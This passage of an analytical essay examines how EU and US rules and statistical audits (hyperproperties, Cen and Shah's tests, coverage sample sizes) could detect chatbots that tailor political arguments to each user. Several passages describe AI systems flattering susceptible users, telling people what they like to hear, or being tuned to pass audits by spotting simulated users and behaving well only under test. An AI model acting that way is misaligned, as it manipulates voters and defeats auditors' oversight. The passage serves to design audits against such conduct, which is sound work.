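This limit would not catch the "Deterrence" list. Meta works out the eligible audience after the advertiser has chosen its targets, so if a campaign uploaded a list of Black voters, that list would be the baseline, and delivering ads evenly within it would produce no variance. Only a limit on the advertiser's own choices could help. For housing ads, the settlement bans targeting options that describe or relate to protected groups, but political campaigns do not have to follow that ban.

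Such a limit is harder to apply to the choice of arguments, although the variance can be calculated in the ballot example. There, the fitted policy gives only homeowners the argument that the measure ends the city's rent rebate. Half the voters rent, so that argument has a variance of 50 per cent. If every argument had to match its baseline exactly, the campaign could do no better than its best uniform message and would lose the 4.5-point gain from tailoring.

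But the same limit would block good advice, as a ban on tailoring would. Suppose one smoker in ten has a medical reason to avoid nicotine patches, and a program shows a warning about patches to exactly those people. The warning has a variance of 90 per cent, far above any limit in the settlement, even though it reaches the people who need it. The eligible audience is a sensible baseline for housing advertisements because everybody who fits the advertiser's criteria should have roughly the same chance of seeing a flat. But people need different arguments, and nobody has agreed on what a fair distribution of them would look like.

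An auditor would also have to decide which groups to compare. For housing, the Fair Housing Act lists them, and one of them, race, can be roughly estimated from surname and postal area. No law lists "people who are easily moved by this argument", and that group changes with every argument. Comparing by party or age would catch some kinds of selection and miss others. The chatbot in the earlier example flatters only the 2 users in 100 who are susceptible to flattery. If those users are spread evenly across parties, sexes and races, the variance is zero for all three.

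There is also no clear wrong to measure. Fair housing law gives people a right to equal treatment in housing advertisements. Voters have no comparable right to hear the same arguments as their neighbours, even where the law limits the targeting of political advertisements, as in the European Union.

Finally, Meta can count how often it shows an advertisement because the advertisement is the same each time. A chatbot writes a new reply for every user, so somebody would first have to sort the replies by the arguments they contain, or use a statistical test to look for differences between users. A developer could also satisfy a limit on variance by making the chatbot less useful to everyone, much as the hair advertisement reached fewer people in both groups. For example, the chatbot could refuse to discuss the ballot measure at all, which would leave no variance.

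## The European Union's rules on targeting political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) limits the personal data that anyone may use to choose an audience for political advertising, whereas the US settlement on housing advertisements compares audiences after a platform has chosen them. It has applied in full in every member state since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The regulation leaves the content of advertisements to other laws, so it has no rule about truth or balance.

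### Which messages count

A message can count as political advertising because of who is behind it or because of its purpose. Any message by, for or on behalf of a party, candidate, office holder or campaign organization counts, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anybody else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. In both cases, the message must also be of a kind that people normally pay for, be part of a political advertising campaign, or be produced through an organization's own "in-house activities".

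Authorities must decide whether a message is of the second kind from features such as its wording, sponsor, timing, audience and aim. The design must be evident from these features, and authorities may not infer it only from the message's actual effect.

The definition is broad enough to cover a charity's paid advertisement for a stricter pesticide bill as well as a party's advertisements. It excludes people's own political opinions, official messages that explain how to vote or encourage voting, and editorial content that no third party has paid for.

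Facebook is not an official source, so that last exemption wouldn't cover its voting reminder. A company that sent the reminder only to one party's supporters, as in Zittrain's scenario, would probably be carrying out in-house political advertising, because the reminder is meant to influence voting behaviour.

### Consent and sensitive data

Anyone who uses personal data to target a political advertisement online must meet three conditions.

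1. They collected the data from the person it describes.
2. That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting does not involve profiling with "special categories" of data, which include political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and health.

Targeting here includes excluding people, and the same conditions cover the software a platform uses to decide who sees an advertisement. A company that sorts people by political beliefs inferred from their likes is using a special category of data, whether or not its guesses are right. The ban on this applies even if people consent.

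The "Deterrence" list would break the EU's rules in several ways. The voters had not agreed to be on it, and sorting them into a category by predicting their political behaviour would very likely count as profiling by political opinion. Zittrain's platform would break the rules too. A reviewer could show this from the data and the consent records, without comparing what different users saw.

The consent condition can also reduce the gain from tailoring when the data is not sensitive. In the ballot example, tailored messages moved the average voter by 6.5 points and the best uniform message by 2. Suppose 30 per cent of voters, evenly split between renters and homeowners, agree to the use of their housing status, and everyone else gets the uniform message. The average is then 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.35 points, so the gain from tailoring falls from 4.5 points to 1.35. A service must offer an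 equivalent version without political advertising to people who refuse consent. If all of them took it, the campaign would average 0.3 × 6.5 = 1.95 points, slightly less than the 2 points from sending everyone the uniform message.

The ban on sensitive data seems well aimed, because Tappin and colleagues' system did as well with one trait, such as party, as with several. The Regulation's preamble also suggests that platforms offer only targeting options that combine up to five categories of data. The binding ban matters more because it excludes party itself. Age and housing status remain available with consent, and they might partly substitute for party.

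Parties may send newsletters to their own members and subscribers without this special consent, unless they use personal data to "further select the recipients and the messages they receive". A party may therefore send all its subscribers one newsletter, but it must meet the three conditions to send pensioners and students different ones.

The limit applies only to online targeting based on personal data. A campaign can still mail different letters to different streets, or advertise beside articles about rent to reach renters. Even so, journalists at Pulse Z think building a lawful database of potential voters has become nearly impossible.

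### What the viewer can find out

Every paid political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor, the election or bill it concerns, and whether the ad was targeted. A longer notice gives the amount spent and where the money came from.

If the sender used personal data, the viewer must also be able to learn which groups it aimed at, which kinds of data it used, and whether an AI system helped. The notice must give the "inclusion and exclusion parameters" and the reasons for choosing them. The notice for the ballot chatbot's "yes" campaign might state that the message was for tenants because the campaign expected them to care about rent caps.

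A renter who read that notice would know which side the sender was on and that the message was tailored to renters, but would still have to guess that there was bad news about the rent rebate. The notice also helps only if renters read it, and the pop-up warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested did not remove the advantage of tailored advertisements.

The Regulation comes close to Titova's remedy by requiring a public, searchable European repository of online political advertisements, which must keep each advertisement for seven years. A pilot of the repository opened on 12 October 2026, but using it is voluntary until the official launch, which has no announced date, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*.

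Journalists, vetted researchers, election observers, civil society groups and rival politicians can also ask for the information directly. The companies have up to a month to answer requests about an advertisement's sponsor and funding, so if the advertisement ran in the last weeks of a campaign, the reply could come after the vote.

### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements

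Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the rules took full effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blames an "untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". It argues that the limits on targeting would make advertisements less relevant, and that redesigning its product might not have satisfied regulators. Politicians can still publish unpaid posts on its platforms.

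Google also withdrew. It objected that the definition is so broad that political advertisements would be hard to identify reliably at scale, according to reporter.gr's *TTPA*, a Greek article based on a Euronews report. TikTok and LinkedIn already banned political advertisements.

Meta's complaint about delivery is partly justified. The consent rule covers the predictions in Meta's auction when they use personal data, so Meta would have had to build a separate way of delivering political advertisements to people who had not consented. The Regulation doesn't ban untargeted advertisements with a label, so in principle Meta could have sold those, but it may have judged that a separate system wasn't worth building for a small part of its business.

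Google's complaint is weaker than it first appears, because sponsors must declare whether an advertisement is political and are responsible for the accuracy of the declaration. A platform must act on a declaration that is "manifestly erroneous", meaning that the error is apparent without further checks, but has no general duty to investigate. Still, a company may not want to rely on how 27 countries will interpret "manifestly". Fines can reach 6 per cent of a sponsor's or provider's annual income or budget, and both companies left for fear of them, according to *У нас няма кой да глобява по новия регламент на ЕС*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

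Supporters of the law can answer that hidden targeting was a real problem and that the companies chose to leave. In the law's preamble, the EU argues that targeting can threaten fairness and equal opportunities in elections, as well as people's right to objective and pluralistic information. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, calls transparency "vital" for citizens to recognise political messages and understand where they come from (*Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance*, 2025).

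Paid advertising let unknown candidates buy attention, and Euronews reported that smaller parties lose most from its withdrawal. But rich incumbents also used it heavily. In the 2024 European elections, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, spent more than €60,000 on one Google advertisement, which got over 10 million views in 11 days. Flemish parties spent more than €1.7 million on Facebook and Instagram, and the far-right Vlaams Belang accounted for a third of that.

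Candidates now depend more on free posts, which a platform's recommendation software still selects for each person. The Regulation's labels and notices don't cover posts that users upload and the platform spreads without payment. Before Bulgaria's April 2026 election, 24 Chasa described a campaign that was moving to networks of fan pages and groups. Those supporting the former president Rumen Radev had more than 1.3 million memberships.

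Dachwitz's *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), a German commentary, argues that Meta and Google's ban on political ads helps the far-right party Alternative for Germany. A party whose free posts already reach many people would presumably lose least from a ban on paid ones. Dachwitz thinks politicians should spend less time asking when they can advertise again and more on making social media democratic.

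### The first year of enforcement

Some national governments were late to enforce the Regulation. Ireland began with a grace period until 31 October 2025, which left its presidential election outside the rules, according to Matheson's *Transparency Of Political Advertising Rules Now In Force* (2025). Bulgaria had not named an authority to impose fines when 24 Chasa reported on its 2026 campaign, and a spokeswoman for its electoral commission asked who would impose them. News outlets do not seem to have reported any fine under the Regulation by late November 2026.

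The best evidence on how the companies' own bans work comes from Cyprus, where researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory searched the platforms' advertising libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates in the 2026 parliamentary election. Carolan (2026) reports the results in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*.

| Platform | Political advertisements found | What the researchers saw |
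|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Fewer than 1 per cent removed while running |
| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers | One removal in the first 220 days |
| Google | 15, from one advertiser | Listed under arts or jobs |

Many of the advertisements on Meta came from candidates' official accounts. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta asked buyers whether an advertisement was political but did not check whether the buyer was a candidate, while Google verified the identity behind each account. That probably explains much of the difference between the platforms, and it suggests that the task Google called hard at scale was manageable when the advertisers were candidates.

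In the 30 hours after the researchers met Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared. The whole project had taken two people about a month each, so finding the advertisements did not take very much work. The project also shows a drawback of banning political advertisements instead of labelling them, since one that passes as ordinary presumably carries no notice of its sponsor or target audience, and its buyer can use the platform's ordinary targeting tools.

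The Commission has opened proceedings against TikTok over how it enforces its own ban, but did so under the Digital Services Act, a wider law on online platforms. The Commission also invited interested parties to Brussels on 4 November 2026 to discuss early experience with the political advertising rules, including how to make them clearer and easier to follow (European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*).

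### A chatbot that nobody pays

The European rules were written mainly for advertisements. The table shows how this Regulation and some related rules would treat a free chatbot that gives each voter the true arguments most likely to persuade them, run by a company that no campaign pays.

| Rule | What it limits | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2024/900, consent and sensitive data | Data used to choose the audience | Probably, if the company meant to sway the vote |
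| Regulation 2024/900, labels on paid advertisements | What the viewer is told | No, because nobody pays |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Data and disclosure in platform advertising | No, because nobody pays |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Personalized recommendations | Only on a very large platform or search engine, if at all |
| Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots | Use of what people type to choose advertisements | No |
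| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative techniques | Probably not, without significant harm |

#### The Regulation turns on design

The definition includes in-house activities, so the rules could apply even without payment. If the company built the chatbot to help one side, its replies would be messages designed to influence a vote. The company would then need each voter's separate consent before using their data to choose arguments, and could not use their political opinions at all. It would also have to explain the targeting to voters, but would not need to add the label required for paid advertisements. The company might argue that the replies are editorial content, but it would then have to accept editorial responsibility for them.

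A chatbot that learned from user approval to give each voter agreeable arguments, without anyone intending it, has no evident political design, and the authorities can't infer one from its effect alone. ChatGPT's memory slant would therefore probably fall outside the Regulation, unless evidence emerged that OpenAI wanted it. So the same replies could be lawful or unlawful depending on how the company came to produce them, which a reader could not tell from the replies.

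Even when the Regulation applies, it does not restrict some kinds of tailoring. If a renter consents to the use of their housing status, the chatbot may mention the rent cap and omit the end of the rent rebate. The Regulation governs whether the chatbot may use the fact that someone rents, but not which arguments it may choose based on that fact.

#### Rules on paid advertising and recommendations

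Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the same sensitive categories. It also requires them to explain the main reasons a person is seeing an advertisement. Both rules cover paid promotion, so they don't apply to the free chatbot. They would still apply to a political advertisement that ran as an ordinary one despite Meta's ban.

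Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is "not based on profiling". A chatbot's choice of arguments probably does not count as a recommendation system, and the duty would apply only if the Commission had designated the service as very large. If both conditions were met, voters could turn profiling off, much as ChatGPT users can already turn off memory. The chatbot could still choose persuasive arguments for everyone who left profiling on.

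Utah's narrower 2025 law on mental-health chatbots restricts companies from using what a person types to choose which advertisements they see. It doesn't apply to a voting chatbot, which is not a mental-health service and whose arguments aren't advertisements for a product.

The idea would also be difficult to apply to political arguments. A company can keep a user's messages out of the process that picks an advertisement because the advertisement is separate from the reply, but a chatbot needs those messages to write the reply itself. Someone who types "I rent a flat, how does this affect me?" needs an answer that takes their renting into account.

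#### The AI Act judges the technique

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause "significant harm". The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it depends less on a company's aims than the political advertising rules do.

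In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people judge for themselves. It accepts that highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data can be manipulative. A chatbot that hides its political aim and always omits the argument a voter most needs might therefore meet the first part of the test.

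The harm requirement is harder to meet. A renter who votes for the measure and loses a rebate is worse off, but a renter who read all eight arguments might have voted the same way and lost it too. The larger harm, if there is one, is to the election as a whole, and proving that the chatbot changed enough votes would require evidence across many users. Most single conversations would easily pass this test. It is much better suited to a chatbot that talks a vulnerable person into ruinous debt than to one that selects true arguments for a tax.

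### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Most of its main bans cover things a reviewer can see on one screen, such as a false claim that a product is nearly sold out.

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling minors or on sensitive data. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also extend this ban to all traders and prohibit personalized prices based on profiling that could harm minors or vulnerable consumers, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The Commission is mainly worried about profiling that influences purchasing decisions (Society for Computers & Law, *Digital Fairness Act*). In large cross-border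 cases, it could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*).

The voting chatbot sells nothing, so the proposal would probably not cover it. The rule on sensitive data could apply to a shopping chatbot that used a customer's depression to choose which true reason to give for buying a holiday, provided that the recommendation counted as an advertisement. The rule would not apply if the chatbot instead used the customer's liking for bargains, because that is ordinary data about an adult.

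The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and some members of the Parliament want it to go further. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Socialists and Democrats group wants non-personalized recommendations to be the default. Kathleen Van Brempt, a member of the group, objects that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user. She was talking about addictive design, but her objection applies equally to a chatbot's memory setting.

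## A test that compares what different users are shown

The European rules limit the data that a company may use to choose an audience, but none requires comparing the arguments that different voters receive. Meta's housing system compared audiences, but only for one fixed advertisement at a time, while a chatbot gives each user a different text. Since at least the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied rules that compare a system's behaviour in different situations, because checking whether a system keeps a secret also requires such a comparison.

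### Why a rule on single outputs cannot be enough

Suppose a computer holds secret and public files. Some users are cleared to work with the secret files, and others can only observe the system's public behaviour. *Noninterference* is the condition that nothing the cleared users do affects what the others observe. The record of one session isn't enough to check this, because it doesn't show what the others would have observed if the cleared users had acted differently.

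In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one run of a system a *trace*. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on what other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. Another of their examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

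An output rule is a trace property, while "the profile does not change what the user gets" is a hyperproperty. In the ballot-measure example, a run is one reader's group together with the message that reader gets. The chatbot that draws at random can send any of 36 messages to a renter or a homeowner, so it has 72 possible runs. The fitted chatbot has two, one for each group, and both are among the 72. Any rule about single runs that accepts every run of the random chatbot must therefore accept every run of the fitted one, even if the checker knows whether the reader rents.

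A stricter rule could catch the fitted chatbot, but it would also forbid some of the random chatbot's messages. The rule "Tell every renter that the rent rebate will end", for example, would forbid half of those it sends to renters. Somebody would also have to write such a rule for each kind of reader and each important argument.

Standard logics for specifying software behavior describe one run at a time. Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014) helped to devise HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to several runs at once. It can express a strict variant of noninterference, which *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes as requiring that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output at every step. If a chatbot user's request is the public input and their profile is the secret, this rule would require the chatbot to give the same answer to the same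 request, whatever the user's profile.

ChatGPT would break that rule even if it had no user profiles, because it almost never gives the same answer twice. A workable rule has to compare how likely each answer is for different users, and one pair of answers can't show that a system has broken it. Clarkson and Schneider make a similar point about average response time. No matter how many slow runs an observer has recorded, enough quick ones could still bring the average down.

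### Five possible rules

P(m | u, q) is the probability that a user with profile u who makes request q gets message m. The simplest policy-level rule requires this probability to be the same for every u. The table lists that rule and four others.

| Rule | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Identical probabilities for all profiles | One slanted message for everybody, and answers fitted to what the user says in the request | Any use of memory or inferred traits |
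| Closeness across one named attribute, such as party | Fitting by any other trait | Answers that change when only that attribute changes |
| Comparable coverage of each argument in each group | Fitting tone, order or wording | Keeping an argument from one group |
| No use of predicted persuasive effect | Choosing by stated interest or medical need | Ranking arguments by how far they will move the reader |
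| Closeness to an unpersonalized baseline | Whatever slant the baseline has | Large changes when the profile is switched on |

In the ballot example, requiring identical probabilities for all users removes the 4.5-point gain from tailoring but still allows the best uniform message, which moves support by +2 points. Reading all eight arguments would move both renters and homeowners by -1 point, so the "yes" campaign ends up 3 points ahead of where it would be if everyone read them all. This remaining slant is easier to counter, because the "no" campaign sees the same message as everyone else and can answer it.

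The coverage rule needs a tolerance, since two groups will rarely get an argument at exactly the same rate. Suppose the share of renters who get an argument may differ from the share of homeowners by up to ten percentage points. The campaign then does best by sending fitted messages to one reader in ten and the uniform message to the rest. This moves the average voter by 0.1 × 6.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.45 points, so the campaign keeps a tenth of the gain from tailoring.

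Comparing outputs cannot show whether a system follows the rule against using predicted effects. Two chatbots could send exactly the same messages, one selecting them for their predicted persuasiveness and the other for their relevance. An auditor would need the training records, which would be enough to identify a reward model trained to pick persuasive replies, like the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. The records would be less useful for a model that has learned from users' approval to tell people what they like to hear, because its training did not use a persuasion score.

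The effect of the baseline rule depends on who chooses the baseline. If the baseline is a random draw of arguments, the average voter moves by -0.5, but if it is the campaign's own uniform message, they move by +2. The rule also limits differences between users, because if everyone's answers are within a distance d of the same baseline, any two users' answers are within 2d of each other.

### Cen and Shah's audit

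In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021), Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology work out how an auditor could test rules that compare users. They consider any rule that requires the platform's algorithm to behave similarly for both inputs in every pair (x, x′) on a list. An input is everything the platform uses to build a feed, such as the user's history and contacts.

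For a ban on targeting advertisements by sexual orientation, the list would contain pairs of users who differ only in orientation. For a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on politics, it would pair left-leaning users with right-leaning ones. The users can be hypothetical, so the auditor doesn't need anyone's personal data. The auditor does need *black-box access*, the ability to enter inputs and read the resulting feeds without seeing the code.

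The test for one pair has four steps.

1. The auditor runs the algorithm on x and x′ and collects two feeds of m items each. A list of numbers describes each item, for example its topic and political slant.
2. The auditor assumes that the items in each feed are random draws from some distribution in a known family with r unknown parameters, and estimates the parameters from each feed. Call the estimates θ and θ′.
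3. The auditor computes D = (θ - θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ - θ′), a squared distance between the estimates. The matrix I(θ), known as the *Fisher information*, gives more weight to differences that the data can measure precisely.
4. The platform fails if D is at least (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 - ε). Here ε is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, and χ²ᵣ(1 - ε) is a standard value that statisticians look up for r parameters.

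Suppose each item has a slant score, the scores in a feed follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the only unknown is the average slant. Then r = 1 and I = 1/0.5² = 4. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chi-squared critical value is 3.84. If each feed has 50 items, the platform fails the test when 4 × (gap)² is at least 2 × 3.84 ÷ 50, or when the gap in average slant is about 0.2 or more. With 200 items per feed, a gap of about 0.1 is enough.

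#### What passing guarantees

Cen and Shah wanted the test to support conclusions about users' decisions, such as how they vote, without the auditor having to observe any. They argue that the algorithm's inputs can affect a decision only through the feed, so nobody can learn more about the inputs from a user's decisions than from the feed itself. If the best possible test cannot tell the two feeds apart, then no test can distinguish the decisions a person would make after seeing one feed from those they would make after seeing the other.

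They describe the test as protecting the "most gullible user", a hypothetical person who believes exactly what the feed suggests. Real people are more stubborn or more distracted, so a feed should affect their decisions less.

This guarantee offers limited protection for elections because it covers only the effect of one feed on one person. A gap in slant of 0.1 might go undetected in a feed of 50 items. If a platform showed feeds that differed by that much to ten million people on each side, the difference in their votes could be easy to measure, even though no individual's choices would show it.

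The proof also assumes that the items are independent draws, but the ballot chatbot always sends two arguments for each side, so its choices within a message depend on one another. An auditor could avoid this problem by treating each whole answer as one item and resetting the simulated user's memory between answers. The auditor must also choose the right family of distributions, and Cen and Shah advise trying several. The false-alarm rate is exact only as the number of items approaches infinity, and they ran no experiments to show how well the test works on real feeds.

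#### A way to pass without closing the gap

A platform can meet the threshold more easily when the items in a feed vary more. Suppose the average slant of left-leaning users' feeds differs by 0.3 from that of right-leaning users' feeds. With 50 items per feed and a standard deviation of 0.5, the platform fails. If it adds more extreme items on both sides of each average, raising the standard deviation to 1, it fails only if the gap is 0.39 or more, so it passes with the same 0.3 gap. The auditor would then need at least 86 items per feed to detect the gap.

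Cen and Shah see a benefit in this, because it gives platforms a reason to show people more varied content, including articles from the other side. They define the *cost of regulation* as the most a platform could achieve without the rule minus the most it can achieve with it, and they prove that under some conditions variety reduces this cost to zero. That result is welcome if the platform wants to keep users interested. If it wants to persuade them, a cost of zero means the rule has not protected anybody. In the ballot example, the rule is meant to take away what the campaign gains by tailoring.

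### Baselines and audits over time

Anyone who compares pairs of users must decide which differences between people should not matter. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, avoid that decision by comparing each user's feed with a *baseline feed*, which is what the user would see without the platform's filtering. On Twitter (now X), this could be posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The paper argues that a rule based on this comparison would fit American law better than a ban on harmful content, because the standard would come from each user's own choices and the government would not have to judge speech.

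The auditor enters each hypothetical user into both the platform's algorithm and a baseline algorithm that the platform also supplies. A random shuffle hides which feed is which. The auditor estimates the parameters of each feed and applies nearly the same test as before, and the platform fails the audit if it fails this test for any hypothetical user. The two feeds can contain different posts as long as their content is similar enough that they should lead to similar decisions, so the platform can still add suggestions and advertisements.

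With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per user, an audit of 100 users would produce about five failures even if the platform complied fully. The auditor has to use a rate of 0.05 per cent per user to keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit at about 5 per cent. In the example with 50 items and a standard deviation of 0.5, this raises the smallest gap that fails from about 0.2 to about 0.35. Auditing more users therefore makes the test of each one less sensitive, unless the auditor also collects more items.

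Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline keeps whatever users have chosen, so somebody who follows conspiracy theorists will still get conspiracy theories. For a chatbot, the obvious baseline is the answer with memory off, which the Princeton researchers used. But the developer decides what that baseline contains, so a company that wanted to favour one candidate could slant the answers everybody gets, and the comparison would not detect it.

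Another limit of a single audit is that an uncooperative platform could comply only while the auditor is looking, as Huleihel and Refael (2024) point out in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*. They propose watching feeds over a period, and they model each item as depending on the one before it. This is closer to how people use a feed than Cen and Shah's assumption that items are drawn independently.

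They also replace the most gullible user with an average over many users. They argue that a hypothetical person who believes everything might be unrealistic and would set off too many false alarms. An average also leaves individuals room to change their minds gradually, but it can hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot treats 98 users in 100 exactly as the baseline would and manipulates the other two, the average difference is at most 2 per cent of the largest possible difference. Cen and Shah test each pair separately partly to prevent this, though their method works only if the auditor thinks to include a susceptible user.

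Huleihel and Refael set a lower limit, below which the platform should pass, and a higher one, above which it should fail. They calculate how many samples their method needs to tell these cases apart. The method needs many observations of what follows each item, so if the rule tolerates any difference, the number of samples grows more than proportionally with the number of different items the platform could show. That may be manageable for 36 ballot messages, but a chatbot can write more distinct answers than anyone could sample, so an auditor would first have to sort them into a small number of types.

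### How many answers a test needs

For the coverage rule, an auditor can use a much simpler calculation. Suppose the auditor collects 20 answers for simulated renters and 20 for simulated homeowners, and an argument appears in 14 of the renters' answers (70 per cent) and 8 of the homeowners' (40 per cent), or 55 per cent of all the answers. If the true rate were the same for both groups, the standard error of the difference between their shares would be √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 0.157. The observed difference of 0.30 is 0.30 ÷ 0.157 = 1.9 standard errors. Researchers usually require at least 1.96 to call a difference significant at the 5 per cent level, so the auditor narrowly fails to show one.

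With 100 answers per group and the same shares, the standard error falls to 0.070 and z rises to 4.3, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. If the true rates were 70 and 40 per cent, an audit with only 20 answers per group would miss the gap slightly more than half the time, because samples vary. The table gives the approximate number of answers an auditor needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting gaps of different sizes.

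| True rates in the two groups | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 42 |
| 55% and 45% | 390 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 1,570 |

The last gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, about as large as the shift towards the user's own party that the Princeton researchers found. An auditor can reduce the number of answers needed by comparing each user with themselves, as those researchers did, because this cancels out differences between people.

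The 100 answers also have to come from enough different people. If the auditor asks one simulated renter the same question 100 times, the test shows only how the chatbot treats that renter, who might differ from other renters in age, postcode and dozens of other ways. Testing all eight ballot arguments separately also raises the risk of a false alarm, meaning a test that finds a difference where none exists. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34 per cent. Raising the required z from 1.96 to 2.73 brings it back to about 5 per cent, and with 100 answers the gap between 70 and 40 per cent still easily exceeds this threshold.

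These tests require the auditor to prove that a difference exists, so a company benefits when the auditor has little data. A regulator could instead require the company to prove that coverage is similar across groups. For example, the company might have to show that an argument's coverage differs by less than ten percentage points between renters and homeowners. Even if the true rates were both exactly 50 per cent, it would need about 430 answers per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing this. That is a small burden for a company that can query its own model as often as it likes. Requiring this proof would also reverse the incentive, because a company with too little data would fail the test.

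### Relevance, proxies and disguises

Requiring identical treatment would rule out answers that many people want. In the ballot example, a chatbot could use its predictions to pick the two strongest arguments on each side for each reader. A renter would get the rent cap, the storm drains, the gap in the cap and the end of the rebate, and would move by 8 - 9 = -1. A homeowner would also move by -1. Reading all eight arguments would move each of them by the same amount, so the chatbot's four arguments inform people about as well as a full briefing would. The rule of identical probabilities, the coverage rule and the ban on predicted effects would all forbid this selection.

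The strictest of these rules compares only users who make the same request. Someone who types "I rent a flat" has made a different request and can get a renter's answer, much as OpenAI's revised Spec lets people ask for a political perspective but tells the model not to assume one. But if a smoker mentioned last month that they had a medical reason not to use nicotine patches, the rule would still prevent the chatbot from taking that into account. That seems a good reason to confine strict rules to elections and other contested questions, and elsewhere to use rules that check a named attribute or allow some tolerance. Even in elections, a strict rule prevents some helpful personalization. That loss is worth accepting only because outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a chatbot that personalizes to help users from one that selects arguments to persuade them, since they would have to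 know which arguments matter to whom.

A rule against using one attribute still allows the use of its proxies. Suppose the chatbot may not use housing status, but a voter's postcode predicts it correctly four times in five. The campaign sends each voter the message that fits their postcode. Renters move by an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (-6) = 3.6 points, because the one in five who get the message meant for homeowners are put off by it. Homeowners move by 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (-4) = 4.8. The overall average is 4.2, so the campaign keeps about half of its tailoring gain. An audit that changed a simulated user's housing status but not their postcode would find no difference.

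Cen and Shah suggest changing the proxies along with the attribute. This helps when there are a few obvious proxies, but a person's age, income, shopping and choice of words all correlate with whether they rent, and a profile with all of them changed describes a different person. The coverage rule handles proxies better because it compares the groups as they are. In this example, the rent-cap argument would reach 80 per cent of renters and 20 per cent of homeowners, and a sample of 20 answers per group would usually reveal a gap that large. The auditor must know who rents or estimate it, as Meta did for race.

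A company that wanted to cheat could try to spot simulated users, since a new account with a tidy history and a list of ballot questions does not look much like a real person's. The Princeton researchers instead sent their questions through volunteers' own accounts, which held real memories. Their fixed set of questions could still have given them away, and volunteers may not resemble other users. An auditor could use both methods and compare the results. If a chatbot treated simulated renters and homeowners alike but treated real ones differently, it would deserve a closer look. Surprise audits throughout the year would also make it harder for a company to behave well only during tests.

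Cen and Shah's method starts from lists of numbers, which social media platforms already have for every post. A chatbot's answer is free text, so somebody first has to record which of the known arguments it contains or rate its slant, and either process can introduce errors. If a labeller misses a fifth of the arguments in both groups, shares of 70 and 40 per cent will look like 56 and 32, and the z-score for 100 answers per group will fall from 4.3 to 3.4. The auditor can make up for that by collecting more answers. It is a bigger problem if the labeller misses a larger share of the arguments in one group than in the other, because more answers will not remove that bias.

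A list of arguments also leaves out tone and emphasis. To check for differences in those, an auditor could shuffle the two groups' answers and train a program to predict which group each one came from. If the program did no better than chance on answers it had not been trained on, the auditor would have good evidence that the two sets were similar in every respect the program could detect. If it did better than chance, the auditor would still have to find out whether it was relying on a missing argument or only on a friendlier greeting.

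### Proof or sampling

For some systems, a program can prove a property of this kind. Clarkson and Schneider show how to do this when two traces are enough to expose a violation. The checker runs two copies of the system side by side and treats each pair of runs as a single run of a larger system. "The two outputs match whenever the two public inputs match" is then an ordinary trace property, so existing proof methods apply. Their result extends to violations that take any fixed number of traces to expose. Finkbeiner reports that a computer can always decide whether a HyperLTL formula holds for a system with a finite number of states, although the work grows very quickly for formulas that mix "for all runs" with "there is a run".

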